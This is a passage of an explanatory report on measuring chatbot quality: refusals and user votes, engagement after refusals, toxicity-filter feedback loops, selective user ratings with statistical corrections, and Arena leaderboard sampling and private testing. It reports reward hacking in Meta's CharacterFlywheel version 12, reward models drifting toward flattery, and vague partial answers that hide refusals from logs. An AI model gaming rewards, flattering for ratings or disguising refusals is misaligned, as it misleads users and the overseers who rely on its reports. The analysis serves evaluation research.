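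*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) extends this reasoning from win rates to market shares. It fits a *discrete choice model*, which uses people's choices to estimate how much they value each feature of an option, to votes from the same platform, later renamed LMArena. The model covers both whether a user sends a risky request and which AI model the user then prefers, given that some may refuse. The paper finds that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares than open-source models but also refuse more often, which gives weaker open-source models a chance to win the risky requests.

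Suppose a proprietary model gets 70% of choices on ordinary requests but only 40% on risky ones, because it refuses many of them. If a fifth of requests are risky, its overall share is 64%. If it and its competitor both had to refuse the same requests, its higher quality might raise its share to 70%. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that a uniform moderation rule could concentrate the market in this way. But their evidence comes from people who vote on individual answers. Someone who pays for a subscription may put up with a few refusals, or cancel because of one, so market shares could respond quite differently.

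### The wording of a refusal

Two models with the same refusal rate can lose different numbers of votes because they word their refusals differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 14% of refusals by Qwen3-8B included an apology or expression of regret, compared with 61% for the larger Qwen3-32B. In Pasch's data, longer ethical refusals won more often, with the win rate rising 9 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in length.

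Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested styles of refusal in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 Americans requests to send to a chatbot and assigned each request a harmless or malicious motive for the participant to imagine. For example, one participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book, and another as someone looking for jokes to use against a group of people. The chatbot refused outright, refused with an explanation, offered something related, gave a vague partial answer or answered in full. Participants then rated their experience, giving 3,840 ratings in total.

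People liked the full answer best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. They liked the partial answer next best, and it lowered their ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The imagined motive made little difference by itself. The experiment used prepared replies and a single exchange, and the researchers couldn't check whether people stayed in their roles.

Partial answers would improve a model's votes, but they would also make refusals harder to find in its log. Zheng and colleagues define partial answers as replies that seem cooperative but are deliberately vague and never say that the model is declining. A program that counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would record them as ordinary answers. A provider that switched from flat refusals to partial answers could then report fewer refusals and better ratings while withholding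 the same information. Partial answers are rare at present. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models seldom gave them, and that reward models, which predict human approval and help to train other models, often gave them the lowest scores of any kind of refusal.

### Whether a vote against a justified refusal should count

Suppose someone asks for help tracking an ex-partner's phone. One model refuses, the other explains how, and the user votes for the explanation.

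The case for counting that vote is that it accurately records which answer the user preferred. Leaving it out requires somebody to decide that the refusal was justified, and providers have an interest in approving their own refusals. Excluding such votes might hide many unjustified refusals, since most of the refused requests in Pasch's data were not flagged as harmful. If providers could dismiss every vote against a refusal, they would lose one of the few signs that a filter has become too strict.

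The case against relying on users' votes is that a refusal often protects someone who has no vote, such as the owner of a phone that a stalker is asking about. The user's displeasure is therefore poor evidence that the refusal was wrong. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants with malicious motives reacted even more negatively to refusals than those with harmless motives. Votes like these can't separate good refusals from bad ones, and a company that used them to train or select models would favour models that help the stalker.

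Which view is right depends on what the provider is trying to find out. It needs every vote, including the stalker's, to predict which model people will choose. If it is deciding which model is better to release, it should leave out requests that no model ought to fulfil and check separately whether each model refuses them.

A model's win rate depends heavily on which refused requests the evaluator excludes. The model in the earlier example wins 46.4% of comparisons when it refuses a fifth of the time. If 30% of those refusals concern flagged requests, as in Pasch's data, and they win as rarely as the others, excluding them raises its rate to 48.6%. Excluding every refusal raises it to 55%. The evaluator should therefore choose the rule before seeing the votes, have people judge each request without knowing which model refused it, and remove the whole comparison when a request is excluded,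 so that the other model doesn't keep a win.

### What people do after a refusal

An ordinary chat shows only one answer, so a user who gets a refusal can't vote for another, but can leave, change the subject or try again. Comparing users who got refusals with everyone else exaggerates how much refusals shorten conversations, because people who send risky requests tend to have shorter conversations anyway.

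Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids much of this problem by using the randomness in chatbots' answers. Because a model picks its words partly by chance, it may refuse a request from one user and answer an almost identical request from another. Kireyev took two large public collections of conversations and had an AI judge label whether each first reply was a refusal. He then compared whether refused and answered users sent another message, matching users whose requests had similar wording and risk scores. A second calculation weighted all the risky conversations by the estimated probability of a refusal.

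The collections covered 15 models, four of which appeared in two sets of conversations, making 19 cases. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. For some models, the estimate changed a lot when Kireyev adjusted it by comparing similar requests. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal before the adjustment, but only 3 points less likely after it.

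A user who sends another message after a refusal may just be retrying the request, but an engagement figure would count that message in the model's favour. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, users seemed about 8 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal, though the margin of error included zero. Of all follow-ups, 41% were empty messages, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request.

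The penalty for a refusal also depends on who is asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points after a refusal in general traffic, but only 2.9 in a sample with more risky requests. The penalty is hardest to measure for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, and its refusals were so predictable that it answered too few similar requests to allow a comparison.

Kireyev's estimates could be wrong if the comparison missed a factor that affected both the refusal and the user's next step, such as wording meant to trick the model. In six of the 13 precise cases, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, but a weaker one could overturn the others. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research sites, and the study measured whether they sent another message, so the figures don't show how many customers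 a company loses.

Retries distort the refusal rate. Suppose 1,000 users each have one task and the model refuses 50 of them. Thirty of those 50 users rephrase their requests, and the model refuses 15 again. The log contains 65 refusals in 1,030 requests, or 6.3%, but the model refused only 5% of first attempts, and 35 users, or 3.5%, ended up without an answer. Linking each retry to the original request lets the analyst calculate all three rates.

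Users who give up after being blocked lower the refusal rate. Suppose biologists send 400 of a product's 10,000 weekly requests, and a filter blocks half of them and nothing else. The refusal rate is 2%. If half the biologists leave, the filter blocks 100 of the remaining 9,800 requests, and the rate falls to about 1%. The filter appears to have improved only because it drove away some of the people it was blocking. The rate also falls if they stay but stop asking about biology, so an analyst should follow a fixed group of users and check whether the subjects they ask about have changed.

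### Why a filter can't be checked on what it lets through

Traffic that got past a filter contains the harmful requests it missed, but none of the harmless ones it blocked. Suppose two filters each receive 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful:

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of what gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 150 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Filter B | 150 | 1,950 | 0.6% |

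The last column makes the filters look almost equally good, although B blocks 39 times as many harmless requests. To find the difference, someone has to review a sample of the blocked requests independently of the filter. If the filter's own verdicts are treated as correct, every blocked request counts as harmful, and B appears to have made no mistakes.

Researchers and AI companies were in a similar position when they used Perspective API to filter training text, rather than users' requests, and then to judge the resulting models. Perspective API is a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" a piece of text is. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers about the tool or based on it. Researchers used it to filter language models' training text in 29 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61.

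In Jigsaw's own early tests, the tool scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and researchers later found that it flagged African-American English too often. If a developer uses it to clean a training set, it removes many harmless sentences in that dialect, so the model learns less of the dialect and seldom writes it. When the same tool grades the model, it flags little and gives a good score. A model that had learned the dialect properly would get a worse score for writing the same harmless sentences.

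Hartmann and colleagues argue convincingly that this check can't catch the filter's errors. The amount of harm the loop did is less certain, because their evidence is qualitative and they didn't measure the loop's effect on particular models.

Jigsaw also retrained the tool without giving it citable version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, even though the text had not changed. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark. Anyone who compared an old model's original score with a new model's score could have mistaken the effect of retraining the tool for progress in safety.

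Jigsaw will shut the tool down on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rescore old results. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a fixed reference. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or openly available classifiers whose scores have a stable meaning, reported alongside those labels.

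## Correcting ratings that only some users give

A rating shows whether an answer satisfied the user, but most answers never get one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined answers from Cider Chat, a tool for Google's programmers, and found that users had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. To estimate approval across all answers, an analyst has to know how the rated ones differ from the rest. The difference depends on the users and on how the interface asks for ratings.

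### How the interface affects what users rate

Users can usually choose whether to rate an answer with the thumbs buttons below it. But Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that the owner of a business account can switch the buttons off for all its members, so whole companies can be missing from Claude's ratings.

Other products, such as Claude Code, ask users for a rating. By default, Claude Code shows the question "How is Claude doing this session?", which users can make appear less often or turn off. Anthropic records only a score from 1 to 3, or that the user dismissed the question. The survey doesn't store the conversation, so an analyst can't check whether low scores came from harder tasks.

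Some survey invitations are random. According to *User satisfaction*, a help page from the chatbot vendor Kapa, each question has a 4% chance of triggering a survey, and a user who gets one can't get another for 30 days. Someone who asks 50 questions in that time has an 87% chance of getting a survey, but it covers only one question, so on average 1.7% of that user's questions lead to a survey, compared with 4% for someone who asks a single question. The surveys therefore underrepresent heavy users' questions, but Kapa could correct for this because it set the probabilities.

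Providers can also use *implicit feedback*, actions that suggest approval without a rating, such as copying an answer, continuing the conversation or accepting a suggested edit. These actions are more common than ratings but harder to interpret. A programmer may copy faulty code to ask a colleague what is wrong with it. A user may continue the conversation only because the first answer missed the point, and a user who got a good answer may close the app without giving any signal.

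People also show approval or annoyance in their next message, and annoyance is more common. In Cider Chat, about 7% of messages expressed negative sentiment and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found, in two public collections of conversations, that negative feedback was common in later messages and positive feedback was rare.

That doesn't mean dissatisfied users outnumbered satisfied ones, because analysing later messages tends to miss satisfied users. The Cider Chat analysis had to leave out conversations with only one user message, about a third of the total, and someone who gets a good answer straight away has little reason to send a second message.

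### Missing at random and missing not at random

Ratings are *missing at random* if, among cases with the same logged data, the chance of a rating doesn't depend on what the user thought of the answer. Otherwise, they are *missing not at random*.

Suppose a chatbot gives 5,000 answers about code and 5,000 about poetry. Users are satisfied with 60% of the code answers and 90% of the poetry answers, or 75% overall. They rate 4% of the code answers and 1% of the poetry answers, whether or not they are satisfied. The log contains 200 ratings for code, 120 of them positive, and 50 for poetry, 45 of them positive. Recorded approval is 66%, because code accounts for most of the ratings. Weighting each topic's approval rate by its share of the traffic restores the 75%.

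If dissatisfied users in both topics are twice as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, recorded approval is 43% for code and 82% for poetry. Weighting the topics equally gives 62%, which is still 13 points too low because the error is within each topic. To remove it, the analyst would need to know which users were satisfied, but that information is missing.

Whether people rate something seems to depend on their opinion of it. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 5,400 listeners of Yahoo's online radio service LaunchCast. 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, 78% songs they hated, and 37% songs they felt neutral about. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

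### How thumbs misled Meta's reward models

Meta runs AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions. The team trained separate models to predict users' reactions to an answer, such as pressing thumbs up or sending another message within ten minutes. It then found several reasons not to use these predictions directly as rewards in training.

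Users often left a clarifying question unrated and then gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. If someone asks for a party plan and the character first asks about the budget, the user may rate only the plan, even though the question made it better. The models that predicted thumbs ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions.

Users also tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people say thank you and good night, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to reward pleasantries and flattery. The predictions also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest answer.

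The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied with the task, such as romantic role-play or image generation. Suppose 90% of ratings for role-play are positive, but only 50% of those for images. A reward model could predict many ratings correctly from the task alone, without learning what makes a good answer to either kind of request. Its scores would then make a model that handles more role-play look better.

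Problems appeared in version 12, released in November 2024. The reward model rated its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' requests, but only 43.7% of the time on internal requests. In a week-long randomised test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited the reward model's errors. The team's rewards combined annotators' preferences with predicted user reactions, so the predicted reactions may not have been the main cause. But their scores had been rising up to version 12, so they did not reveal the problem either.

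After that, the team used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples. A candidate model writes several answers to a user's request, the reward models rank them, and the top-ranked answer becomes an example if it scores highly enough. This is safer because a flawed prediction can only affect the choice among answers already written.

The team also decided to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, but the evidence for that limit is weak. Version 14 reached 68.1% on users' requests and still raised both measures of engagement, by 8.8% and 11.2%. Its win rate on internal requests was 57.3%, so a large gap between the two rates may be a better warning than a high rate on users' requests.

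### How an interface change moves the approval rate

The effect of selective rating can be written as a formula. Let *q* be the true approval rate, the share of all answers that satisfy the user. Let *r*₁ be the probability that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and *r*₀ the probability that a dissatisfied user does. If users rate honestly, then:

**recorded approval = *q* *r*₁ / (*q* *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) *r*₀)**

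The numerator is the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, and the denominator is the share that get any rating. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, recorded approval equals *q*. In the thousand-request example, 80% of answers satisfied the user, but dissatisfied users were four times as likely to rate, so recorded approval was 50%.

Suppose the provider now adds a pop-up asking for a rating, which makes every user 4 percentage points more likely to leave one. A month later, the provider replaces the model with a slightly worse one.

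| | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | True approval | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1% | 4% | 80% | 50% |
| With the pop-up, same model | 5% | 8% | 80% | 71% |
| With the pop-up, worse model | 5% | 8% | 75% | 65% |

The pop-up alone raises recorded approval by 21 points, because dissatisfied users are no longer four times as likely as satisfied users to rate. Someone who compared the new model's 65% with the old model's original 50% would think quality had improved a lot, although it had fallen by 5 points. The provider therefore has to record every change to the rating interface and compare models only on ratings collected through the same interface.

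### Why the recorded counts can't reveal true approval

With buttons only, 10,000 answers would produce 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. An analyst who knows only these counts can't recover the 80%, because very different approval rates would give the same result:

| True approval | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 80 | 80 |
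| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 80 | 80 |
| 20% | 4% | 1% | 80 | 80 |

The counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give two equations with three unknowns, and more traffic wouldn't change that. The counts only narrow true approval to between 0.8%, if every unrated answer was bad, and 99.2%, if every unrated answer was good.

The analyst therefore needs information from outside the counts. This can be an assumption about who rates or a measurement of it.

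### Correcting with assumptions about who rates

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, propose a *hierarchical Bayesian* correction. A Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values, called a *prior*, and updates it with data. "Hierarchical" means that the estimates for different topics inform one another, which helps when a topic has few ratings. The method has four steps:

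1. Group the requests by topic, using software that places similar texts close together.
2. Count the answers, the ratings and the positive ratings in each topic.
3. Estimate *q*, *r*₁ and *r*₀ for each topic, using priors that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. The prior for *q* is vague.
4. Weight each topic's *q* by its share of the traffic to get overall approval, with a range of uncertainty.

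Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several models' answers to the same prompts. They counted a user as satisfied if the answer scored at least 7 out of 10, and simulated which users would leave a rating. Satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate. The true approval rate was 62.5%.

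| Method | Estimated approval | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 26% | |
| Topic weighting, with both groups equally likely to rate | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Different rates for the two groups, the same in every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Different rates in each topic, with vague priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Different rates in each topic, with the priors above | 55% | 38% to 72% |

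Only the last range includes the true value. In 50 simulations, that method's range always included it, while topic weighting gave a narrow range that never did. Yet topic weighting predicted the recorded counts almost as well, so a good fit to the ratings is little evidence that a correction is right.

The method was reliable because it gave wide ranges, typically about 40 points, which are too wide to compare two models that differ by 5 points. The test also favoured the method, because the method's priors were close to the simulation's settings, where satisfied users rated 7% of answers on average. When dissatisfied users in the simulation were no more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points, and the plain average of the ratings by only 2.5. The experiment also left out about half of the answers because their prompts didn't fit clearly into a topic.

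For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the counts on the provider's dashboard. They estimate *r*₁ as twice the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, and they use the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up to estimate how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to rate as satisfied users. Both shortcuts assume that about half of the answers satisfy users.

That is a serious weakness, because putting these two values into the formula for the whole product always gives an approval rate of 50%. With 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down in 10,000 answers, for example, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are both 1.6%, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that their priors are wide enough to allow for such errors, and they advise checking how much the result changes with different priors. Differences between topics may still be informative, but the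 estimate of the overall approval rate starts from an assumption about that rate.

The assumption matters a lot. Suppose a product gets three thumbs up for every thumbs down. The shortcut would imply that dissatisfied users are a third as likely to rate as satisfied ones. But if 75% of users were satisfied, both groups would be equally likely to rate. If 90% were satisfied, dissatisfied users would be three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

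### Learning from answers that nobody copied

Implicit feedback has an additional problem, because a missing copy can mean that the user disliked the answer or simply had no reason to copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for training a reward model on such data. It treats a copy as the product of two probabilities:

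**P(copy) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user acts on a liked answer)**

Suppose we currently estimate that users like 80% of answers to a factual question and copy 70% of the ones they like. Out of 100 such answers, users copy 56. Of the other 44, they like 24 and dislike 20, so each uncopied answer has a 55% chance of being a good one. In casual conversation, people might copy only 5% of the answers they like. If they still like 80% of answers, they like 76 of the 96 they don't copy, or 79%, so we learn almost nothing about quality from the fact that an answer wasn't copied.

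During training, a language model turns each request and answer into numbers, and two small networks use them to estimate the two probabilities. The method uses these estimates to weight three explanations for each uncopied answer: the user liked it but didn't act, disliked it but would have copied a good answer, or disliked it and wouldn't have copied anything. It then adjusts both networks to match those weights and repeats the process. The network that estimates whether users like an answer becomes the reward model.

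Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with known preferences, hiding most of the labels to imitate copying. They measured R², the share of the variation in true preferences that the reward model explained:

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as bad | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
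| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating every uncopied answer as bad, a mistake that several older methods also avoid. ImplicitRM's advantage also shrinks when copying is common. On UltraFeedback, the gap between it and the simplest method fell from about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked to 0.10 when they copied 90%.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method's training objective is unbiased if the probabilities used to divide the uncopied answers are correct, but the copy log isn't enough to check whether they are. If users copy 8% of answers of a certain kind, they may like 80% of them and copy 10% of those, or like 10% and copy 80% of those. The two networks would fit the log equally well if they swapped roles.

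The simulation also made the task easier than it would be in a real product. As Wang and colleagues describe it, every liked answer in a given test had the same chance of being copied. The results therefore don't show how well the method handles the problem it was designed for, which is that users often copy facts but rarely copy conversation. The method also assumes that a copy always means approval, which would be wrong for the programmer who copied faulty code.

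### Surveying a small random sample

A provider can estimate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings by choosing conversations at random and asking those users whether the answer satisfied them. If 400 users reply and 320 are satisfied, true approval is about 80%, with a margin of error of 4 points. At that rate, about 8,000 of the 10,000 answers that drew 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down satisfied the user, and about 2,000 did not. About 1% of satisfied users therefore left a rating, compared with about 4% of dissatisfied users.

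The provider can then use these rates to correct later ratings. If the next 10,000 answers get 85 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, dividing by 1% and 4% gives 8,500 satisfied and 1,500 dissatisfied users. Approval has risen to 85%, although only 59% of the raw ratings are thumbs up.

The provider can check the two results by adding them, since the total should be roughly the number of answers. After the pop-up in the earlier example, the log would show 400 thumbs up, and dividing by 1% would give 40,000 satisfied users for only 10,000 answers. Users' rating habits must have changed, so the provider needs a new survey.

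Marlin and colleagues tested this idea on LaunchCast. They asked listeners to rate ten randomly chosen songs each, and compared the results with the ratings the same people had left while using the service. Data from 400 listeners were enough to estimate how the chance of someone rating a song depended on their opinion of it. The probability was 22.5% for a song the listener would give the top score, and 1.4% for one they would give the lowest. Part of that gap arose because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, so they rarely heard songs they hated.

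The researchers then used these probabilities to predict how 5,000 other listeners had rated their random songs. The average error was 0.71 points on a five-point scale, down from 1.21 for a model that ignored why ratings were missing. The model did much worse when they let it adjust the probabilities using the ordinary ratings, even when it started from the survey's values. It ended up treating almost all the missing ratings as scores of 2. The survey's listeners were not a random sample, since they had clicked a link to take part and had all rated at least ten songs before.

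The original problem can return if some invited users decline to take part. If the provider invites 400 users, 200 reply and 160 of those are satisfied, true approval among the 400 could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Reminders or a small payment can raise the response rate, and recording dismissals, as Claude Code does, helps show how low it is. The provider could also have reviewers grade all 400 conversations, but the grades would reflect the reviewers' opinion of the answers, not the users' satisfaction.

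Even a survey that every user answered would measure only approval. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude got a higher share of thumbs up than usual in conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or making personal decisions for them. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written. To detect such regret, a provider could survey randomly chosen users, then ask the same users a week later whether they still think the advice was good.

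## Comparing models by votes when the platform chooses the pairs

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one answer at a time. In a *preference comparison*, they vote between two models' answers to the same request, so neither model can win because it got an easier question. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) ranks models by these votes. Arena also decides which models to pair, how often to include each one and when to remove one, and these policies can change the ranking.

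### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead fits the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each AI model a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If *d* is A's score minus B's, then on Arena's scale:

**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))**

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A model with a 120-point lead wins 67% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. Leads at the top of the ranking are much smaller. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points.

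Suppose that three models each meet the other two 90 times:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60–30 |
| B against C | 60–30 |
| A against C | 72–18 |

The fitting program can start by giving all three models the same score, which predicts 90 wins for each. A won 132 times, B 90 times and C 48 times, so the program raises A's score and lowers C's. It keeps adjusting the scores until every model's predicted wins match its actual wins. In this example, A ends up 120 points above B, and B 120 points above C. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model.

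### When uneven sampling does no harm

Platforms have good reasons to compare some pairs more often than others. They may want to separate two closely ranked models, score a new model quickly, or show users good answers. If the Bradley-Terry assumption is correct, this uneven sampling affects only the precision of the scores.

Suppose A now meets B 900 times and wins 600, B meets C 90 times and wins 60, and A never meets C. The fit gives the same scores as before. A's lead over B has a margin of error of about 24 points, and B's lead over C has a margin of about 76. The program can still predict that A would beat C 80% of the time, because both have met B, but A's lead over C has a margin of about 80 points.

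The comparisons must connect all the models. However you divide the models into two groups, each group needs at least one win over the other. If no model in one group has been compared with a model in the other, the votes can't determine the gap between the groups. If one group has won every comparison between them, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

### When the ranking depends on who met whom

Real preferences may not fit a single score per model. Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If the platform samples all three pairs equally, the models tie. If it collects 800 votes on A against B and 100 on each of the other pairs, A comes first, 29 points above C, and B comes last, 29 points below C. If it collected the 800 votes on B against C instead, B would come first. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not stop the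 ranking from depending on which pair the platform samples most.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard correction, which divides each vote's weight by the probability that the platform chose that pair. In the example, the platform chose A against B with probability 0.8 and each of the other two pairs with probability 0.1. Each vote on A against B therefore counts 1.25 times and each vote on the other pairs counts 10 times, which gives the three pairs equal total weight and restores the tie.

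The correction gives the scores that would fit best if every pair of models were compared equally often on a fixed mix of prompts. This is only one possible target, and for someone who only wants to know whether model A beats model B, direct comparisons of the two are more useful.

### How removing a model can reverse two others

Suppose Arena's users ask only about writing for one month and only about code the next. Arena compares each pair of models 100 times a month. A is slightly better than B on both kinds of prompt, but an older model, C, is harder for A to beat on writing and harder for B to beat on code.

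| Wins per 100 votes | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing month | 52 | 55 | 75 |
| Coding month | 52 | 80 | 50 |

A and B face the same opponents equally often, so whichever has more wins gets the higher score. The order depends on what happens to C:

| What the platform does with C | A's wins | B's wins | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it for both months | 239 | 221 | A |
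| Removes it after the writing month but keeps its votes | 159 | 171 | B |
| Removes it and deletes its votes | 104 | 96 | A |

In the second row, B's wins over C at writing still count, but A is never paired with C on code, so it can't earn wins there. If later months follow the same pattern, A draws level after 300 more votes against B.

Weighting every pair equally would make B's lead permanent. A's win rates against B and C add up to 1.07, B's against A and C add up to 1.23, and new votes between A and B don't change either total. The correction for uneven sampling also can't add votes on code for a model that is no longer on the platform.

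*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in a simulation of four models and 2,000 comparisons. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind of task and 20% of the time on the second. Halfway through, as the tasks changed, the researchers removed the model that was weaker on the first kind, which changed the order of the whole group. They chose those win rates, so the simulation shows that removal can reorder models but not how often it has done so on Arena.

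Arena's prompts have changed over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these battles involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena also found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers in the chat. It added terms to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct for both biases.

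### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* audits Arena by combining records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. To find unreleased models, the team collected about 5,800 battles in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them, a method that can misidentify some of them.

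The audit found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before launching its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested 10. A provider could test many variants and release only the one that scored best. Arena published a score only for the released model, so readers didn't know how many variants had done worse.

The highest of several scores partly reflects luck. Suppose a provider submits 50 identical copies of a model and each gets 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles. Chance alone typically moves each score about 6 points from its true value, and the highest of the 50 will be about 14 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a similar figure, 11 points, from the platform's own simulation.

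Singh and colleagues reported a much larger boost from simulated variants, but their text gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the platform's technical reply, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width determined the result. In the published paper, the researchers describe generating battles and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to them. Either way, the boost depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had to assume.

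They also tested real models. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped. A 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 20, but this also means that chance alone can move a model several places. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may have reflected a real difference between the versions.

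LMArena also argued that the effect of luck on a model's score disappears as the model collects new votes after release. That is true, but the real advantage from picking the variant that Arena's voters like best remains. LMArena considers helping providers find that variant part of a good benchmark's job. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want the same things as the provider's customers, but otherwise the provider may release a variant that suits its customers less well.

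Willison objected that LMArena didn't address this selective publication in its first public reply. LMArena discussed the size of the boost in a later reply, but a published score still doesn't show how many attempts a company needed to get it.

The two sides also disagreed about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues said the policy was unstated and found no private models from academic labs. LMArena said that it had published its rules in March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Both accounts could be accurate if private testing was open to every provider but only some knew how to use it.

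### Sampling rates, removals and access to data

The audit found that the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI each took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

Uneven sampling also gives some companies more data, because a provider that runs its own model for Arena receives the prompts sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The published paper gives a similar figure, 8.9%, but only for fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models raises it to 38.6%, so most of the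 disagreement is about which models to call open.

To measure how useful such data are, the team trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion weights, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena battles. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
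|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena answered that the result isn't evidence about the live ranking, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that doesn't show that models trained on Arena data would gain equally on both. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge, but much weaker evidence about how many points a company gains on the leaderboard. Some gain is plausible, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January.

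The audit also found that Arena had cut 205 of the 243 models to almost no battles, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The cuts affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models, a modest difference. Without notice of when each model left, nobody can check for reversals like the one in the example.

### What Arena changed afterwards

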